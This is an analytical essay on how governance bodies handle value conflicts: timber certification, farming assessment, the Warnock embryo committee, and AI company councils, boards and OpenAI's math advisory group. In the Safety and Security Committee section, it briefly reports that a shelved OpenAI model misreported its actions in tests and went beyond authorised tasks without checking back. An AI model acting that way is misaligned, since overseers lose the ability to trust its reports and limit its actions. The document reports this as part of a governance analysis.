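### Timber: a standard that lasted and a founder that left

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is still operating a quarter of a century after the dams commission disbanded. Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded it in 1993 to certify wood from responsibly managed forests. Each member joins an economic, social or environmental chamber. The chambers have equal voting weight, and a proposal needs a majority in each, so two chambers cannot outvote the third. Companies and organisations are members and cast their own votes, so nobody has to guess what the timber industry or the environmental movement would accept.

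The FSC also has some power of its own. It can withhold its label, though it cannot stop anyone from cutting down trees. Companies whose customers want the label therefore have a reason to follow rules they dislike.

Greenpeace International, a founding member, announced in March 2018 that it would not renew its FSC membership. It complained that the FSC had become a "tool for forestry and timber extraction" (*Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group*, 2018). The FSC replied that it was indeed a tool for responsible forest management, which includes harvesting, and that this was its core mandate, but it denied allowing deforestation. An organisation that decides how to log responsibly can satisfy people who care about both forests and timber, but it has much less to offer someone who has concluded that a particular forest should not be logged at all.

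Greenpeace was split over leaving. Greenpeace Canada (2018) remained a member because it thought certification in Canada could help protect woodland caribou and Indigenous peoples' rights, and it attributed Greenpeace International's decision to leave partly to uneven results between countries. According to the FSC (2018), Greenpeace would also stay involved in the United States and New Zealand. The national organisations presumably share most of their values with the international one, so this part of the dispute looks more like a disagreement about whether certification works than about values. Greenpeace International also said it would not join any other timber certification scheme, so it was not leaving to find a better-balanced one.

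Other critics do blame the balance of power. Earthsight's open letter *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform* argues that industry has increasingly drowned out the environmental chamber, and notes that the forest campaign group Fern has also left. The letter comes from campaigners, but its complaint could be true even with equal votes. A chamber with a veto can block a weaker standard, but it can't pass a stricter one alone or make inspectors enforce the existing one. Companies can also usually afford to send more people to more meetings.

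### Farming: the companies left before the end

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) had a much larger subject, how to feed a growing population and reduce poverty. The World Bank and six other international bodies sponsored it. Governments, companies and civil society groups shared the oversight, and hundreds of experts from different disciplines wrote the text. The sharpest conflict was over genetically modified (GM) crops. Part of the conflict was about evidence, such as whether the crops raise yields, but people also disagreed about how to weigh higher yields against small farmers' independence.

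The decision rule gave experts the final say over the reports and governments the final say over the summaries. Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report*, a sympathetic account, describes this as new to governments and UN institutions. Under the rule, a government or company could comment on a chapter it disliked but could not rewrite it.

In January 2008 the biotechnology companies Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF resigned from the IAASTD, as Adam (2008) reported in the *Guardian*. A draft had highlighted the risks of GM crops and failed to back them as a way to reduce poverty and hunger. GMWatch's *The row over the IAASTD report*, a critical account of the walkout by one of the synthesis report's original authors, quotes the industry's complaint that the draft did not "adequately reflect the role of modern science and technology", including the industry's own. A Syngenta scientist had been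 one of the authors on biotechnology, so the companies had a voice, but they could see that they were going to lose.

Governments met that April to approve the results. SourceWatch's *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development* lists 58 that approved them and three that did not fully approve the global report: Australia, Canada and the United States. Those three were about 5 per cent of the governments listed, but they are among the world's leading agricultural producers, according to *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*, a catalogue entry by the UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES. Some of the 58 also recorded reservations about particular passages. The IPBES entry describes the assessment's effect on policy as difficult to judge.

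The companies gave up very little by leaving. The assessment could not regulate them, and staying would have added credibility to conclusions that could hurt their sales. A timber company that leaves the FSC, by contrast, loses a label its customers may want. Greenpeace's situation was more like that of the biotechnology companies, because it had no timber to sell and its membership mainly benefited the FSC's reputation. Members with so little to lose are likely to leave when they are defeated on something that matters to them, even if the body has allocated its seats fairly.

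### Embryos: a divided committee and a lasting law

Britain's embryo committee had the most durable result of the four, though it had no matched teams of opponents and its report was not unanimous. The world's first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, and four years later the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Ministers appointed 16 members, including doctors, lawyers, a scientist and theologians. Their views covered much of the range on embryo research, but they did not sit as delegates for either side.

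The committee proposed letting scientists study human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and making it a crime to keep one alive there for longer. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* explains that before this stage the spinal cord and nervous system have not begun to develop, so the embryo cannot suffer. This is a good reason for the limit if suffering is what matters, but not for someone who believes that an embryo has the same moral status as a child from fertilisation.

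Some members held views close to that, and they said so in print. The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) includes three formal expressions of dissent. The first concerned surrogacy. In the second, three members opposed all research on embryos. In the third, four more opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee divided nine to seven on that question. Warnock wrote that it would have been surprising if the members had been united on such sensitive issues.

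Many people outside the committee rejected its answer. Within months, an MP presented a petition in which 2,962 constituents asked the House of Commons to forbid embryo research unless it was solely for the embryo's own benefit (Hansard, *Human Embryos*, 1984). In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for the principle of a bill that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of time. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act then made the 14-day limit law.

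Warnock said in Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule* that the fixed limit was the only reason the proposals got through Parliament. A limit in days is easy to understand and enforce, and it reassured MPs who feared that one kind of research would lead to another. But scientists and patients' groups also campaigned hard in those six years, so the committee wasn't solely responsible for the change of mind.

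The rule was also easy to keep because, for most of its history, it prohibited something that nobody could do. Researchers took more than 30 years to learn to keep an embryo alive for 13 days, which was longer than the committee's members had expected. Supporters of embryo research therefore gave up almost nothing in practice, while opponents had lost on whether it should happen at all. The compromise is being tested only now that people have something to gain from breaking the rule.

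Researchers can now sustain embryos for longer, and many think that studying the third and fourth weeks of development could explain some miscarriages and congenital disorders. In 2024 the HFEA, the regulator that the Act created, recommended extending the limit so that researchers could apply case by case to study embryos for up to 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Parliament would have to change the law first. Warnock had opposed an early extension because she thought the public needed more time to understand the research.

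The two sides also disagree about what the public wants. The HFEA cited evidence that people would support an extension if regulation was robust. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, replied that the regulator had ignored overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. Both claims can be true, because people choose whether to respond to a consultation and those who do often have strong views, so the responses don't show what most people think.

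The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, is trying a more careful method. *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* describes the council's plan to review the science and ethics, hold a public dialogue and then compare policies. The dialogue included a summit of more than 100 people, announced in *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026). Members of the review's working group sit in a personal capacity and do not represent organisations, much as members of Warnock's committee did. In December 2026 the council's *Public dialogue* page still presented the future of the rule as an open question.

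The Netherlands has reopened the question that divided Warnock's committee most evenly, which was whether scientists may create embryos for research. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to allow it, as Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports. After 42 years of further argument in several countries, the senators were split about as evenly as the committee had been. They kept the 14-day limit.

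### A harsher verdict from 40 initiatives

Four cases are a small sample, and a much larger review reached discouraging conclusions. The research organisation MSI Integrity spent a decade studying 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set international standards for companies, and published its findings in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). Each initiative had a governing body shared among different interests, standards that affected human rights, and a way to check compliance, such as monitoring or a complaints process. The FSC is this kind of body, but the dams commission and the Warnock Committee were not, since each wrote a report and disbanded.

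MSI Integrity's review concluded that the "grand experiment has failed", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*. The initiatives did not reliably detect abuses, hold companies to account or give victims a remedy. They also rarely gave seats to the workers and communities they were supposed to protect, who mostly had to rely on campaigning organisations to speak for them. MSI Integrity still thought the initiatives could be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust, but that governments should not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

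The best reply to the review is that MSIs should be judged against what would exist without them. *Rethinking MSIs*, a response published by the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic and subtitled "Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast", considers the review in the context of serious failures of national and global governance. Civil society groups began working with companies on voluntary codes because governments were not regulating multinational companies properly, so the fair comparison is often with no oversight at all. Under Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit, an initiative that detects few abuses may pass if nobody else would have detected any.

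The defence is weaker if an initiative makes regulation less likely, for example because ministers can point to the label as evidence that the industry is dealing with the problem. A review of 40 initiatives can't settle whether that happens, because it has no comparison group of similar industries without an initiative. Its findings also concern enforcement more than values, but they suggest that a body which succeeds at dialogue may fail at nearly everything people expected the dialogue to lead to.

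### What went with success?

If success means that a body's main decision became a rule with some force, the timber and embryo bodies succeeded, and the dams commission and the farming assessment did not.

| Body | Were the seats balanced between sides? | Was the question narrow? | Did members have a mandate from constituencies? | Could an authority enact the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
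| Dams commission | Roughly, though governments disputed it | No | No, they served as individuals | No |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Yes, by chamber | Fairly | Yes, members vote for themselves | Yes, through its label |
| Farming assessment | Mixed, without equal blocs | No | Governments only | No |
| Warnock Committee | No, ministers chose individuals | Yes, on embryo research | No | Yes, Parliament |

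Among the four bodies, balanced membership did not reliably lead to success. The dams commission probably had the most carefully negotiated membership, but governments ignored its guidelines, while a committee that ministers picked themselves produced a law. Success also did not require mandates from constituencies, since Warnock's members had none.

A narrow question and an authority that could act both match the outcomes perfectly, so we can't tell from these cases which of them mattered. Warnock had both, since she could answer her question with a number and Parliament could enact it. Separating the two explanations would require a body with a narrow question and nobody to enforce its answer, or one with a broad question and a government committed to acting on the answer.

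With only four cases, even a perfect match between a factor and success is poor evidence of a cause. Suppose four factors have nothing to do with success and each is present in two of the cases. Each factor has a one in six chance of matching the two successes exactly. If the factors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 52 per cent. The four bodies are also well-known examples rather than a random sample, and they dealt with different subjects in different decades. Causation may also run partly the other way, because governments may be readier to enact an answer that was already becoming acceptable.

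These cases can disprove a general claim, which takes only one counterexample. The dams commission showed that agreement among opposing members is not enough to make their constituencies agree. Agreement among members also isn't necessary for a lasting rule, since the 14-day limit came from a committee whose members published their disagreements.

Enactment did not end the disagreement either. British opponents of embryo research still think it is wrong, and Right To Life UK still campaigns against it. But they have mostly pursued their case through petitions, consultations and Parliament, so they seem to accept Parliament's authority to decide. That authority existed long before Warnock's committee and did not depend on who sat on the committee. The dams commission had no such institution behind it, so people who disliked its report could disregard it.

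## How have AI companies' boards and safety councils handled conflicts over values?

Unlike the dams commission, an AI company's advisory body advises an organization that can act on its advice almost at once, because the company controls the product. The company can also ignore the advice or close the body, as Google and Axon had shown before most of today's councils existed.

### Two early failures

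In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, mainly because of her opposition to transgender rights. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he would not serve. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

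Choosing someone like James makes sense if a company wants its advisers' opinions to match the public's. Many Americans share her views, and a panel made up mostly of academics might otherwise have had nobody who did. But the petitioners did not think a company should balance opinions on their transgender colleagues' rights. An opinion quota can't resolve that dispute, because the organisers have to decide which opinions deserve a seat before they can balance them. James would also have been only one of eight members of a council that could not bind Google, so the protest was probably less about her influence over the company than about the honour of giving her a seat, which makes it a dispute over what Pitkin calls symbolic representation.

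Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of the 12 members resigned. Axon paused the project and later set up a different advisory council.

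Only eight members had voted against the trial, so unless the membership had changed in the meantime, at least one of the nine who resigned had been willing to let police try armed drones. The members had stayed on the board together despite this disagreement, but most of them left when the company announced a much larger plan than the one they had rejected.

Google might have saved its council by choosing a different conservative, or none. Changing the membership of Axon's board probably wouldn't have kept it together unless the new members were willing to be overruled.

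### The well-being council and "adult mode"

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. It began with eight members, and OpenAI's page about the council later listed six. Those six are a researcher on young people's use of social media, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies AI and children, a computing professor who studies technology and mental health, a psychology professor who designs therapeutic games, a specialist in using technology to treat depression and anxiety, and a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation.

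Hours after the introduction, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Critics included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the businessman Mark Cuban, who doubted the company could keep children out. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to the age limits on R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

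OpenAI had already decided to go ahead despite members' reservations when the council met in January 2026. A *Wall Street Journal* article, carried by Hindustan Times, describes the members there as unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

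Figures supported the worry about minors. At one point, OpenAI's age-estimation software mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have led to around 12 million of them being classified as adults.

Some of the company's staff worried about compulsive use, or about users drifting towards more extreme material. Others were uncomfortable with the existing ban, because people had once used similar reasoning to suppress other subjects considered taboo, such as LGBT content.

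OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's erotica feature in early March, saying that other products came first, but still intended to release it. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026), summarising reporting by the *Financial Times*, gives several reasons. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees couldn't see what erotica had to do with the company's mission, and some investors thought the "relatively small upside" did not justify the risk to its reputation. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar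 opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council got the result it wanted, at least for now, but how much it contributed is unclear. Its objection in January did not change the decision, and OpenAI shelved the feature two months later, when engineers, employees and investors had also objected. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. But council members had warned of dangers including emotional attachment, which OpenAI now wants to study. Their warning also reached the press before the company shelved the feature, which probably made the feature harder to defend.

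OpenAI continued to work with the council. In late February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described a feature, developed with council members, that would let adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify when they might need support. Before that, individual members had helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. In these cases OpenAI had already decided to act and wanted to do it well. The members' advice had no immediate effect in the erotica dispute, which was about whether to act at all.

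### What does a unanimous objection show?

The January meeting may have been unanimous because erotica in chatbots is such a bad idea that any sensible group would have rejected it, or because OpenAI had assembled people who were bound to agree. A simple calculation can help show how surprising unanimity would be if the members had been chosen by lottery.

| Share of the population that would object | Chance that all six members object | Chance that all eight object |
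| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 12% | 6% |
| 90% | 53% | 43% |

If the public was at all evenly divided, chance is a poor explanation for the council's agreement. But unlike a random group, the council's members knew the research on technology and mental health, had discussed the plan with one another, and had heard the company's account of it. People with quite different values could reach the same conclusion in those circumstances.

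The objections about dependence and access by minors were both predictions of harm, and nobody reported a member arguing that erotica is wrong in itself or that adults should not have it. Some members might have dropped their objection if age checks had worked and dependence had turned out to be rare. Others might have objected even if only a few users became dependent. OpenAI could have distinguished these views by asking members whether to launch the feature now and, separately, whether to launch it if research found little harm, because members who agreed on the first question might have disagreed on the second.

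The members' professions probably had some influence. Clinicians mostly hear about technology from people whose lives have gone wrong, and seldom from people who enjoyed an erotic story without any harm. But one member saw some value in people's emotional bonds with chatbots, according to the Ars Technica report *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*.

The listed members did not include anyone whose background suggested a stake in allowing sexual content, such as a novelist who writes sex scenes or a gay man who remembers when companies treated any mention of his life as obscene. Two or three such people might well have ended the unanimity, and they might have pressed the other members to explain what evidence would satisfy them. A divided council would have better reflected the range of public opinion, but it would also have been easier to overrule.

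Altman's remark about moral police is, in effect, an argument about authorization. No electorate gave OpenAI or the council the job of deciding what adults may read. This is a fair reason for a company to hesitate before imposing its own or its advisers' moral opinions on hundreds of millions of people.

It does not follow that permitting erotica is neutral. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video, and to block scenarios without consent. Whatever its reasons, a company that draws those lines is already deciding what adults may have. It also had an interest in the outcome, because Altman had suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue. (Two months before announcing the plan, he had told an interviewer that he was proud of the company for resisting temptations like a "sex bot avatar".)

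The conflict seems to have been partly factual. Altman's principle does not answer the objection about children, because it concerned freedom for adults, and he agreed that minors needed protection. On that point, he and the council seem to have disagreed mainly about a factual question, whether software could tell minors from adults well enough, and a question of values, how many mistakes were tolerable. The objection about dependence is harder to reconcile with his position, because it concerns adults too, and protecting adults from their own attachments is the sort of paternalism he said he wanted to avoid.

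### A committee that can stop a release

The specialists who objected to erotica had no power to veto it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can veto releases, but The Next Web does not mention the committee in its account of the dispute.

Accounts differ on how much power the committee has. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has described requesting delays, but Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch, that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. The difference matters less if the committee can extend a delay for as long as its concerns last, since it could then block a release indefinitely. If management can refuse a requested delay, the committee's power is closer to the well-being council's than it appears.

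Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. At OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre to study how to tell whether an AI model could threaten its makers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

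Companies often gain credibility by appointing a respected critic, whether or not the critic changes anything. Christiano tried to prevent this by writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed the decision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had not accurately disclosed its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking back.

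The committee's part in the decision is not publicly known. The explanation came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and neither Rai's report nor the Associated Press story in CityNews, *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), mentions the committee. The AP story attributes the decision to concerns that the company's researchers had raised. The committee may have insisted on the decision, approved it, or only heard about it. Management may also have acted first because it expected the committee to refuse, in which case the power to delay had an effect without being used. Outsiders can't distinguish these possibilities, so by Christiano's standard they can learn something about OpenAI from the episode but very little about the committee.

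It is also only a mild test of how the committee handles values, because almost nobody wants a model that misreports its actions. Jain did say that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and setting "the bar" means deciding how much deception to accept in exchange for a more capable product. But it is easier to agree that a model falls below the bar than to decide where the bar should be when the benefits are large and the faults are rare.

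A committee with power also depends on what employees tell it. That autumn OpenAI fired three members of its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press or exceeding their mandates when dealing with outsiders, and warned that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators and to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This is the dismissed employees' account, but if they are right about the fear, choosing better committee members will not help much, because the committee can't delay a release over a fault that nobody reports.

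Committees of this kind are likely to become more common. On 29 September, leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that would have each company set up a committee of its directors to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. CityNews describes the committees' duties but mentions no requirement about which directors should sit on them.

### A trust that chooses directors

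Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct control over products. The trustees choose directors, and the directors supervise the chief executive, whose company decides what to release. This is a slow way to stop a particular model, but it is better suited to a lasting conflict, such as when management keeps putting revenue ahead of the company's stated purpose.

Anthropic's board selected the first trustees after a search. Under rules the company published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms, have no financial stake in the company, and elect their own successors. The first five included the heads of a research institute and of two organisations working on global health and poverty, as well as Christiano, who left in 2024 to work for the US government. The trust has appointed directors including Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder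 of Netflix.

This arrangement makes the trustees more independent than advisory council members, because management can't decline to renew them, but it also makes them accountable mostly to one another. The trust is supposed to serve humanity in the long run, but future people can't raise objections, and nobody outside the trust and the company votes on its trustees.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with a trust in place that elects and removes a majority of its directors, so buyers could know that they were not getting control of the board. The listing puts new pressure on this arrangement because the possible cost of a cautious decision is visible every day in a falling share price, while the benefit of preventing an accident is invisible. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose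 and the interests of people the company affects. The law does not specify how much weight to give each, so the trust's choice of directors is partly a choice of values.

The 2023 rules also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so it matters who the stockholders are. Early investors had accepted the trust as a condition of investing, whereas a pension fund that holds the shares because they are in an index has made no such choice.

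### Choosing members for expertise and mission

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust choose members for their knowledge and commitment to a mission, and neither gives seats to constituencies such as users, workers or particular countries. There is a good case for this when the body has to stop dangerous releases, because its members need to judge for themselves whether a test was sound and whether the company's explanation of a strange result is plausible.

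A shared mission also has a practical advantage over representing separate constituencies, because representatives may feel obliged to bargain for their own groups. It would be alarming if a director dropped an objection to an unsafe model in return for better prices for small businesses. Outsiders can also hold members to a mission, although "benefit humanity" is vague enough to justify both releasing a model and withholding it.

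The case for expertise is weaker for deciding whether to accept a risk than for estimating it. Other specialists might persuade Christiano to change his estimate of next year's risk to 2 per cent, or 8, but their knowledge of how models work isn't enough to decide whether faster medical research would justify taking that risk. Billions of the people who would bear it do not use the product and will see little of the profit.

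Selecting for mission also narrows the range of values on the body. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligent AI is unlikely to be asked to help a company build it safely, or to accept. The pool of suitable people is also small, as Christiano's service on both companies' bodies illustrates. Such people can still disagree sharply with management, though mostly about how to achieve a goal they all accept. Christiano did so in the statement announcing his appointment, and he listed slowing development "as necessary" among the measures companies can take.

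Adding representatives would not solve this easily, because bodies of about five people have far too few seats for everyone at risk. A more practical approach would be to leave the technical judgement to specialists and open the value judgement to outsiders. A company could publish the level of risk its committee will accept, before anyone knows which model it will affect, and let outsiders challenge it. OpenAI and Anthropic could do this without changing who sits on their committees.

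### Do nine mathematicians speak for mathematics?

OpenAI's conflict with mathematicians is unusual because the two sides could agree that the company's model had solved a problem and still disagree about whether this was good for mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. In an open letter that month, 25 leading mathematicians argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their fear that mass-producing true-or-false statements could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

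OpenAI approached some mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. AGMAI has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members take no payment and publish their recommendations. They offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics, but they have no power over what those companies do.

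AGMAI is clearly more independent than the well-being council. OpenAI contacted only some of its nine members and does not take part in their discussions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

Authorization is more difficult. Martin Hairer, one of the nine, wrote that the group's main aim is to represent the interests of the mathematical community as well as it can, but conceded that the nine "clearly don't form a representative sample". He claimed substantive representation but not descriptive representation, which is consistent. All nine work at leading institutions in the United States or western Europe, and a lecturer in Lagos or a doctoral student looking for a first job might define the community's interests differently. Another member, Melanie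 Matchett Wood, described the goal as serving "the best interests of mathematics and the future of mathematics", in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). Her goal is not quite the same as Hairer's, since mathematics could advance faster while employing fewer mathematicians.

The group tried to make up for its narrow membership with a survey, which received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) states that a clear plurality of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people chose whether to reply. For comparison, Hairer reports that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the statement that led OpenAI to seek advice. The survey is better evidence of what mathematicians think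 than nine people's impressions, but it is not a mandate.

The recommendations, published on 29 September, open with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, which other researchers can't use. They then set out principles for releasing results responsibly if companies produce them anyway. A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. The company mentioned that it had been consulting the group, which had not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Hairer had predicted that companies would try to use whatever the group said for publicity.

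The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, condemned the release. *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, in The Indian Express, reports the association's complaint that OpenAI had overlooked the central premise of the group's advice. The complaint is only partly convincing, because OpenAI had announced more than 100 of its results before the group asked it to stop producing more, and publishing existing work does not breach that request. The dates do not show whether the company kept testing after 29 September.

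The association used the group's words against OpenAI, but the two disagree about what mathematicians should do. The association urges them to stop working with OpenAI. Hairer thought that refusing to talk would let the company portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites, and that people who won't explain how to do better are in a weak position to complain later. The mathematician Jerome Buzzi replied under Hairer's article that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet scholarly standards if they had cared. He suggested that mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves.

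The association reportedly has 752 members, so it has no better claim than the group to speak for the whole field. Mathematics does have institutions that could give either body a stronger claim. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI that a working group of mathematicians released in June 2026. The union could ask its national members to nominate some of the advisory group, or to confirm the present nine for a fixed term. Mathematicians who want to boycott OpenAI would then know whom to lobby or replace, though they would still disagree with those who want to negotiate.

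## What have Meta's Oversight Board and public panels on AI settled?

Meta's Oversight Board can order Meta to remove or restore a post, while the nine mathematicians who advise AI companies can't make OpenAI do anything. The Board is therefore better evidence of how an outside body with some power handles conflicts over values. Governments have since set up their own AI panels, but these mostly write reports.

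Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018 after a series of scandals, including the sharing of millions of users' personal details without their consent and hate speech that contributed to abuses against the Rohingya in Myanmar. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's account of its first five years, people inside the company acknowledged that executives should not make such consequential decisions about content on their own. The board chose its first cases in October 2020.

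### How the board picks members and decides cases

The Oversight Board had 20 members in July 2026, all serving fixed terms. According to its *Working in Partnership*, members have lived in nearly 30 countries and speak more than 30 languages. Their politics also vary. Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former Social Democratic prime minister of Denmark, served alongside Michael McConnell, a former judge appointed by George W. Bush. Because the board now selects its own members, their claim to be independent is stronger than their claim to be authorized representatives.

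Users can appeal to the board, and Meta can refer cases to it. A panel of five considers each full case, with at least one member from the region the post concerns. The panel looks for consensus and otherwise decides by majority. A majority of the whole board must then approve the result. The published decision includes dissenting members' reasons but not their names.

In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Kenji Yoshino describes two steps in the Board's reasoning. Members first ask whether Meta applied its own rules correctly, then whether those rules comply with international human rights law, much as a judge might apply a statute and then test it against a constitution. A rule can fail the second step if, for example, it is too vague for users to follow or restricts more speech than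 its purpose requires.

Meta must obey the board's rulings on particular posts, but it only has to reply publicly to the board's recommendations within 60 days. In 2023 the board told Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Yoshino recalls that members waited anxiously, because Hun Sen could have expelled Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta removed the video but declined the board's recommendation to suspend his account.

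Yoshino prefers human rights law to ethics as a standard because he finds ethics too subjective and too dependent on who is deciding. Countries have developed human rights law over decades, and Meta can't rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. But countries wrote it mainly to restrain governments, and the board concedes that applying it to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination".

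The law strongly protects expression but allows restrictions for the sake of other people's rights, national security or public order. If a board like this one had to decide what a chatbot may say about assisted dying, Brooks could cite the right to life and Roberts the right to privacy. They would agree on a list of values and a method for discussing them, but would still have to decide how much weight to give each value.

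### What the board has changed

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos report that, by the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, but responses include refusals, and the summary gives no adoption rate.

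The board's staff ask Meta for proof and publish their own assessment, so the board's figure doesn't rest on Meta's word alone. The figure is still hard to interpret, because a small change of wording counts as much as a new system, and a company that adopts part of a recommendation may leave out the part that mattered.

Even a fully adopted recommendation can have modest effects. At the board's urging, Meta began to label images, audio and video that people had made or altered with AI. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items and clicked on the labels on 6 million of them, less than 2 per cent, though people can learn something from a label without clicking on it. Meta has not acted on some other recommendations. After the company wrongly removed posts from opposing sides of the American abortion debate, the board asked it to publish regular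 data on how accurately it enforces the rule involved, but it has not done so.

Some of the board's clearest successes came from knowledge of a language or region. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta removed posts with a slogan against the country's supreme leader that can be translated as "death to Khamenei". The board explained that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei", and Meta agreed to allow it while the protests continued. Posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the same Instagram accounts and pages. A board from one country could have missed the distinction, although members also use outside comments and have received more than 11,000 of them. The disagreement was mainly about what people meant, so better information could settle it.

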